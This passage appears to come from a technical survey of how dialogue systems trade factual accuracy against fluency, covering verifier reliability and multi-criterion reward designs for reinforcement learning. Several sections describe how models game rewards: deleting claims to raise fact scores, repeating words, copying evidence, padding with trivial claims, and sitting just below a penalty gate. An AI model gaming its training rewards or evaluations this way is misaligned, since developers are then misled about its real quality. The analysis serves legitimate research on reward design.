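This is weak evidence, because the annotators rated only 50 replies per system and many of the systems are variants of the same model. Nearly all the OpenDialKG replies also got the top fluency rating, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. That is a problem for using perplexity as a guide to fluency, because perplexity can differ widely between systems that people find equally fluent.

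A text's probability gives some information about its fluency. Liu and colleagues compared several measures with human fluency ratings of news summaries. BARTScore and GPTScore, which rely on the text's probability, had rank correlations of 0.356 and 0.403 with the human ratings, compared with 0.455 for GPT-4 as a judge. Both probability measures are calculated in light of what the text is responding to, whereas *Fine-Refine* calculates the perplexity of each unit on its own.

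One correction for rare words is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which compares the probability of a text in context with how common its words are in general. For a text $W$ of $N$ words,

$$\text{SLOR}(W) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\ln P(W) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_u(w_i)\right]$$

where $P_u(w_i)$ is the overall frequency of word $w_i$. A rare surname has a low probability in context but also a low overall frequency, so the two largely offset each other. The correction doesn't help when the words are common and the fact itself is unexpected. The years 1818 and 1820 are probably about equally common in print. If GPT-2 gives 1820 the higher probability after "Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in", the wrong date keeps its advantage under SLOR.

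### Do people agree with the factual labels?

For their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label 100 samples from each test set, with a third settling disagreements. The automatic labels, which came from Llama-3.3-70B, matched the settled human ones in 78% of cases on both sets. Some of those matches would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

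Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On HybriDialogue, $p_o$ is 0.78 and $p_e$ is about 0.37, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37), or 0.65. On OpenDialKG it is 0.67. The first two annotators agreed with each other about as well, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.61.

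The model applies the labels about as consistently as people do. But the annotators worked from the same instructions as the model, so their agreement shows only that they apply the rules in the same way, not that the rules are good.

Disagreement over 22% of labels doesn't invalidate a gain of 7.63 points. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true statements and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, a real gain of 10 points in the fact score is measured as 8. Random mistakes therefore make improvements look smaller. They produce a false gain only if they affect the original and refined replies differently.

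*FineDialFact* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test, with 1,000 atomic facts from replies to the same two sets of conversations. Human annotators labelled 381 of them "Supports", 97 "Refutes" and 522 "Not Enough Information". The best F1 on the HybriDialogue half was 0.75, from GPT-4o with worked examples in its prompt, or 0.74 in the conference version (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.3-70B's kappa on that half was 0.53 to 0.60, depending on the prompt, lower than the 0.65 in the smaller test. On the OpenDialKG half it was 0.69 to 0.77, higher than in the smaller test.

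Two of the models that check their own replies in *Fine-Refine* did much worse. On the HybriDialogue half, Mistral-7B labelled 62.8% of the facts correctly when told to reason step by step. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 45.2% correctly without that instruction and 72.0% with both the instruction and worked examples. If they do no better inside *Fine-Refine*, about a third of the labels in their feedback are wrong, so the rewriting model may delete true statements or keep false ones.

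"Refutes" is the rarest label, so the fact score is sensitive to small errors. The HybriDialogue half has 181 supported facts and 55 refuted ones, which gives a fact score of 76.7%. If a verifier changed ten supported facts to "Refutes", which is 2% of all 500 labels, the score would drop to 72.5%.

Some of the hard cases are disputes about how strict to be. In an example from *FineDialFact*, a reply gave the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, while Wikipedia had 80,698. With worked examples in its prompt, Qwen3-32B accepted the figure as reasonable rounding, which counted as a mistake because the human label was "Refutes". People often round numbers in conversation, and someone who asked which stadium has a high capacity would hardly feel misled. A chatbot that follows this label will say 80,698, which is more accurate but a little less natural, so in such cases the strictness of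 the label creates some of the trade-off.

Human labels are also imperfect. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2026) splits replies into claims and checks them in sequence as the conversation proceeds. In a human evaluation, this improved agreement between annotators and exposed inconsistencies in existing test collections.

### Fact checkers that improve on average

An obvious way to improve a weak verifier is to fine-tune it, or train it further on labelled examples. In *FineDialFact*, after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels and reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 81.4% of the HybriDialogue facts correctly, more than GPT-4o did. But a fine-tuned verifier can score higher overall and still make mistakes it didn't make before.

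In *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) compared six small verifiers before and after fine-tuning on three sets of dialogue examples. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones, rose in all 18 comparisons. But in each comparison, the verifier's answer went from right to wrong in between 3.1% and 12.5% of the cases examined.

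In one such case, the word "it" in a reply refers to a diet discussed earlier in the conversation. The evidence mentions the "Paleolithic diet", which seems to fit the reply if one ignores the conversation. The verifier correctly answered "Refutes" before fine-tuning but answered "Supports" afterwards.

To see whether this was a pattern, Park and Zubiaga hid words in either the evidence or the conversation and measured how much this weakened the verifier's support for the correct label. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the verifier relied more on the evidence, relative to the conversation, in the newly wrong cases than in the cases it still got right. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, this held in all 18.

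The finding has limits that Park and Zubiaga themselves point out. They chose a narrow set of cases in which a pronoun has a clear referent, and only 7 of the 18 confidence intervals exclude zero. They call it a recurring pattern, not a causal estimate. Still, it resembles what happened to the chatbots trained on FaithDial, which followed the evidence closely and lost track of the conversation. (*Fine-Refine* doesn't fine-tune its verifiers, so this is a warning about one way to improve it.)

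Other studies have found similar side effects. In *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (2023), fine-tuning fact checkers on dialogue made them better at checking dialogue but reduced their accuracy by up to 15% on FEVER, a standard test of standalone claims. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) examines scores that require both the right label and the right evidence. For four trained verifiers, most of a 9.61-point gain remained when the researchers held the labels fixed, so the improvement mostly reflected better evidence rather than better labels. None of the four correctly labeled any claim "Not Enough Information".

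### Raising the fact score by deleting claims

Even with perfect labels, a chatbot can raise its fact score by saying less. The table shows the *Frankenstein* reply after three different edits:

| Version | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Dialogue fact score | NEIP | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| Date corrected to 1818 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
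| Date deleted | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Everything deleted except "Mary Shelley wrote it" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The dialogue fact score is the same for all three edits. The last edit, which contains the fewest facts, does best on both NEIP and FActScore. Deleting the wrong date keeps the user, who asked about the novel, from being misled, but only the first edit gives them the right date.

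*Fine-Refine*'s largest gain in the experiments, for Qwen on HybriDialogue, could have come from deletion alone, without any new or corrected facts. The published scores imply that of every 100 units in the original replies, about 33 were supported, 12 refuted and 54 unverifiable. If the model had only deleted four of the refuted units and 15 or 16 of the unverifiable ones, the fact score would have risen from 73.22 to about 80.85 and NEIP would have fallen from 54.26 to about 48.37, which match the scores Chen and colleagues report after three rounds.

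Chen and colleagues don't break down the units per reply by label or compare their number before and after refinement, so it's unclear whether the rewrites mostly deleted units. Counting the supported units per reply before and after would largely answer this. If that count rose, the rewrites added correct information, and if it stayed the same while the total fell, they mostly deleted units.

In the 2025 paper, a system with a higher fact score wasn't always rated more informative by people. On OpenDialKG, the team's trained system, GA-DRG, had a higher fact score than G-Retriever (87.73 against 84.79) but a lower human rating for informativeness (0.60 against 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 2). Both measures rose when the team gave ChatGLM-6B selected facts and a version of the conversation with its pronouns resolved. On the same conversations, its fact score went from 70.91 to 76.46 and its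 informativeness from 1.11 to 1.28. Each system had only 50 rated replies, so neither difference in informativeness is very reliable.

### Shared evidence

*Fine-Refine*'s feedback and its final fact score both depend on Wikipedia and use the same three labels. The rewriting model receives feedback on which statements in the reply Wikipedia supports, and then revises it. Because the fact score measures how many of the revised reply's statements Wikipedia supports, some improvement in the score is almost guaranteed.

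Errors can also pass through both stages. Suppose a chatbot correctly names a small club that took part in a tournament, but the relevant Wikipedia article lists only other clubs. The verifier may label the claim "Refutes", and the model then deletes it. The final check relies on the same article and would also have counted the claim as false, so the fact score rises even though the reply has lost a true statement.

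The feedback and the fact score overlap only partly. To produce feedback, *Fine-Refine* searches for passages by meaning, while the fact score in the 2025 paper looks up articles by the names in the conversation and the claim. If Chen and colleagues kept Llama-3.3-70B as the final verifier, the model that scores the replies also differs from the ones that wrote and checked them. Different models can still make the same mistake when given the same article.

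Shared evidence is less of a problem for the comparison with Self-Refine, because Chen and colleagues gave that method the same verifier and passages. It matters more for the comparison with the unrefined replies, which the models wrote without evidence from Wikipedia. PLEDGE's plan editor also learned from the kind of scores later used to evaluate it, and its better scores didn't come with better human ratings. In a stronger test of *Fine-Refine*, people would check the original and refined replies against sources other than Wikipedia and rate how natural each one sounds, without knowing which version they were reading.

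## How do training methods merge several criteria into one reward?

*Fine-Refine* gives a model factual labels and fluency scores as text, and the model resolves any conflict between them. In reinforcement learning, the developer must decide in advance how to resolve such conflicts, because each reply receives a single number, the reward. The model writes a reply, a scoring program computes its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more probable, repeating this over thousands of prompts. The trained model can then answer without rounds of checking and rewriting.

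Several recent methods use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$A_i$ is the reply's "advantage". Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Many methods also subtract a penalty, based on KL divergence, when the model's word probabilities drift far from their starting values. This penalty protects fluency indirectly, because the starting model already writes well.

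### One pair of replies under five rules

Reply A scores 0.95 for facts and 0.60 for fluency. Reply B scores 0.80 and 0.90. The better reply depends on the rule:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 50% on facts | 0.775 | 0.85 | B |
| Weighted sum, 80% on facts | 0.88 | 0.82 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.74 | 0.85 | B |
| Floor: fluency must reach 0.7, then the fact score decides | excluded | 0.80 | B |
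| Gate: add fluency to the fact score only if the fact score reaches 0.9 | 1.55 | 0.80 | A |

With a weight of $w$ on facts and $1-w$ on fluency, the weighted sum prefers A when

$$0.95w + 0.60(1-w) > 0.80w + 0.90(1-w)$$

which simplifies to $w > 2/3$. A leads by 0.15 on facts and B leads by 0.30 on fluency, so facts have to count more than twice as much as fluency before A wins.

With a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on the other. Under equal weights, a perfectly fluent reply with a fact score of only 0.71 would beat B, by 0.855 to 0.85. With the harmonic mean, B would still score higher, by 0.85 to 0.83.

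Floors and gates don't allow this exchange, but they create cliffs. A model has every reason to reach a fluency of 0.7 and none to go further. If all the replies in a group fall below the floor and get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. (A developer can also apply a floor after training, to choose among finished replies.)

### Early weighted sums

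Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, trained a small GPT model on PersonaChat. These conversations are open-domain, but the "facts" are statements from the speakers' invented profiles, such as "i 'm 40 years old", and not claims about the world. The reward adds four parts:

$$R = 0.40R_1 + 0.16R_2 + 0.22R_3 + 0.22R_4$$

$R_1$ measures consistency with the profile. For each profile fact, a classifier estimates the probability that the reply entails it and the probability that the reply contradicts it. $R_1$ is the average of the first minus twice the average of the second. $R_2$ is the similarity in meaning between the reply and the previous message. $R_3$ and $R_4$ stand for fluency:

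$$R_3 = \frac{4 - \text{NLL}(r)}{4} \qquad\qquad R_4 = 1 - \frac{\text{repeated words}}{\text{all words}}$$

NLL is the natural logarithm of the reply's perplexity, capped at 4. A perplexity of 10 gives an $R_3$ of 0.42, 20 gives 0.25, and anything above about 55 gives zero. Because this scale is the same for every reply, $R_3$ can show whether one version is more predictable than another, which *Fine-Refine*'s rescaled scores can't.

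Seven judges compared replies to 100 conversations before and after this training. The share of replies consistent with the profile rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, and contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. There was no sign that the replies read worse. Their plausibility rating, which covered coherence, grammar and lack of repetition, went from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5.

Training on one part at a time shows how a model can game each of them:

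| Reward | Consistent replies | Contradictory replies | Repeated words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ only (profile) | 34.0% | 1.4% | 36.2% | 25.4 |
| $R_2$ only (coherence) | 12.2% | 1.4% | 13.4% | 21.4 |
| $R_3$ only (probable wording) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 12.2% | 4.8 |
| $R_4$ only (no repetition) | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 21.4 |
| All four | 14.1% | 1.3% | 9.6% | 12.4 |

With $R_1$ alone, a model whose profile said "i like hunting" answered every message with "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting". With $R_3$ alone, the model wrote highly predictable replies that almost never referred to its profile. $R_4$ penalizes only words that repeat immediately, so it would miss a repeated sentence such as "i also fix airplanes. i also fix airplanes."

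Mesgar and colleagues chose the reward weights by trying about 30 combinations and keeping the one whose replies shared the most words with human replies. The best combination scored 20.75, while weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 scored 20.57. Elsewhere in the search, raising one weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered the score from 20.25 to 17.64. Such a large drop from a small change looks like noise between training runs, so the exact weights probably aren't meaningful.

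*Leftover Lunch* (2023) also used a sum for conversation, on FaithDial. Its reward adds scores for faithfulness, fluency, engagement and diversity. In an unweighted sum, the score that varies most from reply to reply has the most influence on the ranking.

#### Rewards for parts of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, moved from one score per reply to separate scores for its parts. Their main task was answering questions at length from given passages, not conversation. Human annotators marked errors in T5's answers, and three reward models learned from their marks. One judges the relevance of each sub-sentence (the stretch between commas or semicolons), one judges the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one judges the completeness of the whole answer. The reward for each word fragment $a_t$ is

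$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score for criterion $k$ on part $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when fragment $t$ ends that part and 0 otherwise, so the model receives each score at the end of the part it rates. The last term is the drift penalty, which Wu and colleagues include to keep the text fluent.

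They then kept the weights for accuracy (0.5) and completeness (0.3) fixed and changed only the weight for relevance:

| Relevance weight | Relevance score | Accuracy score | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Emphasising relevance made the answers shorter, less accurate and less complete. The reward arithmetic helps explain the change in length. A true but irrelevant sentence with one comma gains 0.5 for accuracy and loses the relevance weight twice, once for each sub-sentence. Its net reward is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2. At a weight of 0.2, padding therefore raises the reward even before counting any gain in completeness.

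Removing a reward altogether had a larger effect. Without the relevance reward, average length on the development set rose from 102 to 179 as the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the accuracy reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and hallucinated a lot.

Separate criteria were also easier to learn than an overall preference. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. When people compared answers from the fine-grained method with those from ordinary preference training, the fine-grained answers won in 30.5% of cases, lost in 24.5% and tied in the rest.

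The accuracy model was right about 77.8% of sentences, and its mistakes were often on sentences that paraphrased the passages heavily. A chatbot could exploit this weakness by copying the passages, which is a safer way to earn the reward than paraphrasing, but a copied encyclopaedia sentence rarely sounds like conversation.

#### Inferring the weights from an expert

In *Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations*, Du and Ji (2023) used expert judgments to weight two automatic scores in one reward. One score measures a reply's similarity to a human reply, which they call accuracy, and the other measures its similarity to the evidence, which they call faithfulness. For each of two information-seeking dialogue datasets, an expert compared 25 pairs of replies, and Du and Ji picked the blending coefficient whose rewards correlated best with the expert's choices.

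The best coefficient was 0.04 on MultiDoc2Dial, where users ask about long official documents, and 0.92 on FaithDial. These coefficients gave the highest correlations possible, but those were only 0.23 and 0.29. With 25 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. The idea is attractive, but 25 pairs are too few to establish how to weight the criteria against each other.

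Training with the blend raised both scores on MultiDoc2Dial, but on FaithDial the model learned to copy the evidence. Its word overlap with the evidence rose from 75.5 to 94.7, while its two measures of similarity to human replies fell by 0.9 and 2.6 points. When a user said they wanted to become an accountant and learn more about accounting, the trained model recited nearly the whole evidence passage. Du and Ji's overall measure, the sum of four scores, still rose by 19.3 points, almost entirely because of the extra overlap.

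Du and Ji also tested a reward more relevant to naturalness, the verdict of a classifier trained to tell human replies from machine ones. On FaithDial the classifier was 96% accurate, but training a model with this reward made its replies less faithful and less similar to human replies. Du and Ji suspect that the classifier had learned shortcuts, such as how many words a reply shares with the evidence. A naturalness reward can be accurate on existing replies and still fail when a model is trained to maximise it.

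### Rewarding the facts that a reply includes

The newer designs come from work on long-form writing, medical advice, sales and customer service, and mathematics. They address problems that a chatbot's reward would also have, but none of the experiments tests them on open-domain conversation.

A reward for factual precision alone encourages a model to say less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) counter this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* by also rewarding coverage. Before training, they have the model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small "truthfulness" model that can score a claim without searching for evidence.

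During training, a program compares each answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent ($C$), contradictory ($X$) or missing ($M$):

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}$$

$R_{\text{truth}}$ is the average truthfulness score of all claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. The full reward is

$$R = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1R_g + R_l + R_f$$

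where $\kappa$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ add up to 1. $R_g$ comes from a model of human preferences and is meant to keep the text readable. $R_l$ penalises excessive length, and $R_f$ rewards the required format, in which the model's reasoning and its answer appear in separate sections.

The *Frankenstein* reply shows what the recall term adds. Assume a checklist of four facts (Shelley wrote the novel, was a Londoner, was born in 1797 and published it in 1818), a truthfulness model that makes no mistakes, and the team's preferred weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Leaving the stormy night aside, the versions score as follows:

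| Version | Recall | Precision | Truthfulness | Factual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong date | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Date corrected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Date deleted | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Only "Mary Shelley wrote it" | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Unlike the dialogue fact score, this reward gives the highest score to the edit that supplies the right date. It still scores the four-word answer above the original, so a cautious model can gain by saying little, but it gains less.

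Li and colleagues varied the factual weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, FActScore and recall come from separate test sets, and the win rates show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on two further sets:

| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | FActScore | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
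| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.695 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.434 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Training for truthfulness alone produced the highest FActScore but the answers the judge preferred least. The formula still included a general-quality reward, but its weight of 0.1 was too low to prevent this. The recall term raised perceived quality far more, though some of that gain may come from the judge's preference for longer answers.

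How much $R_g$ contributes is unclear. When the team trained an ordinary conversational version of Qwen2.5-14B, they dropped $R_g$ and relied on the drift penalty to preserve writing quality. The model's FActScore still rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, and it won 97.6% and 67.1% of the quality comparisons. The drift penalty may be enough without $R_g$, but nobody has compared the same model with and without it.

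A model can game the recall term in a different way, by stating everything it knows about the subject. That much detail suits an essay, and the length penalty limits it, but someone who asked only who wrote *Frankenstein* doesn't need Shelley's birth year. For chat, the checklist would have to contain what the user would want to know at that point in the conversation.

### A factual penalty that switches on gradually

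*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes the same pressure towards caution in a model for medical advice. A judge model checks each answer against a list of weighted criteria, which gives a task reward between 0 and 1. The team describes two ways a model can game a penalty that is subtracted from this reward in proportion to the share of false claims. It can add many true but trivial claims, so that two false claims out of 10 become two out of 20 and the penalty halves. It can also write short, timid answers to avoid making false claims.

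Their solution has two parts. The first is a weighted penalty:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\, b_k}{\sum_k w_k + \epsilon}$$

The program groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so paraphrasing a true claim doesn't lower the penalty. For each remaining claim $k$, $b_k$ is 1 if the verifier labels it refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. The weight $w_k$ is the claim's greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer, which the team intends to measure how central the claim is.

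The second part is a gate that depends on the task reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}} \qquad\qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \times \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.20}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Almost none of the error penalty applies when the task reward is below 0.75, so training can focus on the task, and nearly all of it applies above 0.95.

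In the team's comparison, training without a factual penalty produced a task score of about 0.68 but raised the hallucination rate to about 0.08. A constant penalty reduced hallucinations but sharply lowered the task score. A gated penalty cut the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the task score at about 0.665. In the finished model, fact-aware training reduced refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. Much of the damage from a factual penalty therefore seems to come from applying it too early or too bluntly.

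The formula has a loophole of its own. Consider answers in which 20% of the claims, by weight, are bad:

| Task reward | Share of the penalty applied | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.751 |

Raising an answer's task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers its reward unless its errors are also fixed. A model could therefore score just below the gate and keep its false claims. This can happen only when more than 8% of the claims are bad. The average in the team's experiments was about 8% or lower, so the loophole may matter only for the worst answers.

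Padding may also remain. A filler sentence that makes one simple claim closely resembles that claim, so the claim gets a high weight even if it is trivial. Grouping removes repeated filler, but not filler made up of different true remarks.

Another problem for chat is that an "uncertain" claim counts as heavily against a reply as a "refuted" one. This is reasonable for drug doses, but in the *Frankenstein* reply it would penalise the remark about a stormy night, unless the program that extracts the claims skips opinions.

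### Weights that change during training

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, studied the conflict between correctness and naturalness in ByteDance's sales calls and customer service. Their chatbot has to get a user's credit limit or loan interest right and still sound like a person. When they simply added a reward for correct reasoning to a reward for response quality, both reasoning and response quality were worse than when they trained on each reward alone. Training also became less stable, with the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rising from 0.030 to 0.073.

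The MORE system separates the two goals. At each step, the model first practises recalling details from user profiles and calculating with them, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then freezes a copy of the model, and the model trains on its replies with a penalty for drifting from that copy. Correctness enters this second stage mainly through the penalty, so the reward can focus on the reply.

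The reply's reward is still a weighted sum, covering qualities such as naturalness, consistency with the profile, fidelity to the conversation and coverage of the user's needs. MORE sets the weights anew as it trains. It measures how strongly each reward would change the model (the size of its gradient), ranks the $n$ rewards from strongest to weakest, and assigns

$$\lambda_j = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(j) - 1}{n}$$

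With four rewards, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in order of rank. With only facts and fluency, they would be 1 and 0.5, or two thirds and one third of the total. Replies A and B would then tie at 1.25 if facts ranked first, but B would win by 1.30 to 1.075 if fluency did.

Li and colleagues removed each component in turn on the sales data:

| Version | Naturalness | Reasoning | Fidelity |
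|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Without adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| Without separate stages | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Without practice in reasoning | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 |

The adaptive weights made the biggest difference to naturalness. However, the reward and these scores both use a judge model to measure the same qualities, so part of the gain may come from learning the judge's preferences. But professional annotators, who rated 241 replies per system, also put MORE ahead of the three systems compared with it on every quality. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with theirs.

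MORE also raised sales conversions among real customers by 16.5% over 14 days, compared with a scripted system that picked from prepared lines. That comparison shows little about how to combine rewards, and a sales call can convert a customer without sounding natural.

Ranking rewards by gradient gives the largest weight to the reward that is already changing the model most, so an easy reward could crowd out a difficult one. A large gradient also does not mean that a quality matters to the user. In a conversation about medicines, for example, factual accuracy should carry a high weight even when naturalness would be quicker to improve.

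### Putting the scores on a common scale

In the example of A and B, facts needed two thirds of the weight because the fluency scores were twice as far apart. More generally, a reward that varies a lot can dominate a weighted sum even when the others have substantial weights, according to *Decomposer* (2026), a study of turning music into computer code. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that if GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, the update depends only on the sums and no longer reflects which criterion each reply did well on.

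Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order of the replies. The difference from GRPO appears when a third reply, C, joins A and B with 0.90 for facts and 0.75 for fluency. With equal weights:

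| Reply | Facts | Fluency | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | −1.09 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.87 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.22 | +0.22 |

Adding the scores before normalising favours B, because fluency varies about twice as much as accuracy in this group. Normalising each score before adding gives the two criteria equal influence, so C, which is above average on accuracy and average on fluency, ranks first.

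Normalising isn't always better. It gives one standard deviation of accuracy the same weight as one standard deviation of fluency, so the relative weight of a raw point on each scale changes with every group of replies. It also magnifies trivial differences. Naturalness ratings of 2.93, 2.94 and 2.95 would become −1, 0 and +1, exactly like the fluency scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the table. The rescaled fluency scores in *Fine-Refine* have the same problem. Since modern chatbots often get naturalness ratings close to 3, a developer who used this method could be training on noise in the judge's ratings.

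In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, normalising first usually helped. A small Qwen model learning to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and followed the required format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 76.3%. When the training instead left out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

Their mathematics experiments are closer to the conflict between accuracy and fluency, because the two rewards compete. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 word fragments. The length limit was much easier to learn. The model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

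Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, broke the limit. Only at 0.25 was there a clear effect. Liu and colleagues then tried a gate, under which the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
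|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalising first, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalising first, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate and separate normalisation together, the model became more accurate and far more concise than before training. Either change alone left its accuracy below the starting level. With the gate in place, changing the weights also had a more predictable effect. Weights therefore don't reliably reflect priorities when one criterion is much easier to satisfy than the other.

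A chatbot's developer could copy this design by rewarding naturalness only in replies whose fact score reaches 0.9. The fact check would be less reliable than in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. A verifier that mislabels a fifth of claims would withhold the naturalness reward from some accurate replies and give it to some false ones. A model could also reach the threshold by making a single safe claim, such as "Mary Shelley wrote it".

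## Does the trade-off persist in larger and newer models?

The models that rewrite replies in *Fine-Refine* have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the loss of naturalness might be a weakness of small models. A larger model could perhaps correct a date and keep the sentence natural. There is good evidence that larger models do better on both accuracy and conversation, but much less that they can improve one without worsening the other.

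### PaLM at three sizes

*Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Aksitov, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of Google's PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. PaLM is an old model now, but the range of sizes is unusually wide. The test used 100 conversations from the QReCC collection, each ending with a question and paired with the web page that contains the answer.

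Human raters first judged 400 replies from the largest model, half of which it had written without any evidence. Five people decided whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, where the model had evidence, whether the evidence supported it. This was expensive, so the team built two automatic scores and checked them against the raters:

- **Attribution.** An entailment model compares the reply with each pair of neighbouring sentences in the evidence and keeps the highest score. It agreed with the raters on 87% of replies, up from 75% when it read the whole passage at once. The raters' own verdicts matched only 93% of the time when they saw the same replies in a different layout.
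- **Sensibleness.** PaLM reads the conversation and predicts the raters' verdict. It was wrong about 4% of the time.

Aksitov and colleagues use sensibleness as their measure of fluency, but a reply can make sense and still sound stiff. Sensibleness is closer to a measure of context maintenance, so the study provides little evidence about naturalness.

Larger models scored higher on both fluency and factual accuracy. A model that always picked the most probable word had about the same harmonic mean of the two scores as the next larger model with random word choice. Giving the model the evidence and the earlier conversation mattered more than increasing its size or reducing randomness.

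### Global and local trade-offs

Aksitov and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "trade-off". A global trade-off concerns the positions of different systems on a plot of the two scores, and the way to reduce it is to pick a better system. A local trade-off concerns one system under a fixed limit, where changing a setting raises one score and lowers the other. These made-up scores show how a larger model can win globally and still face a local trade-off:

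| Model and setting | Attribution | Sensibleness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, more room for history | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Small, more room for evidence | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Large, more room for history | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
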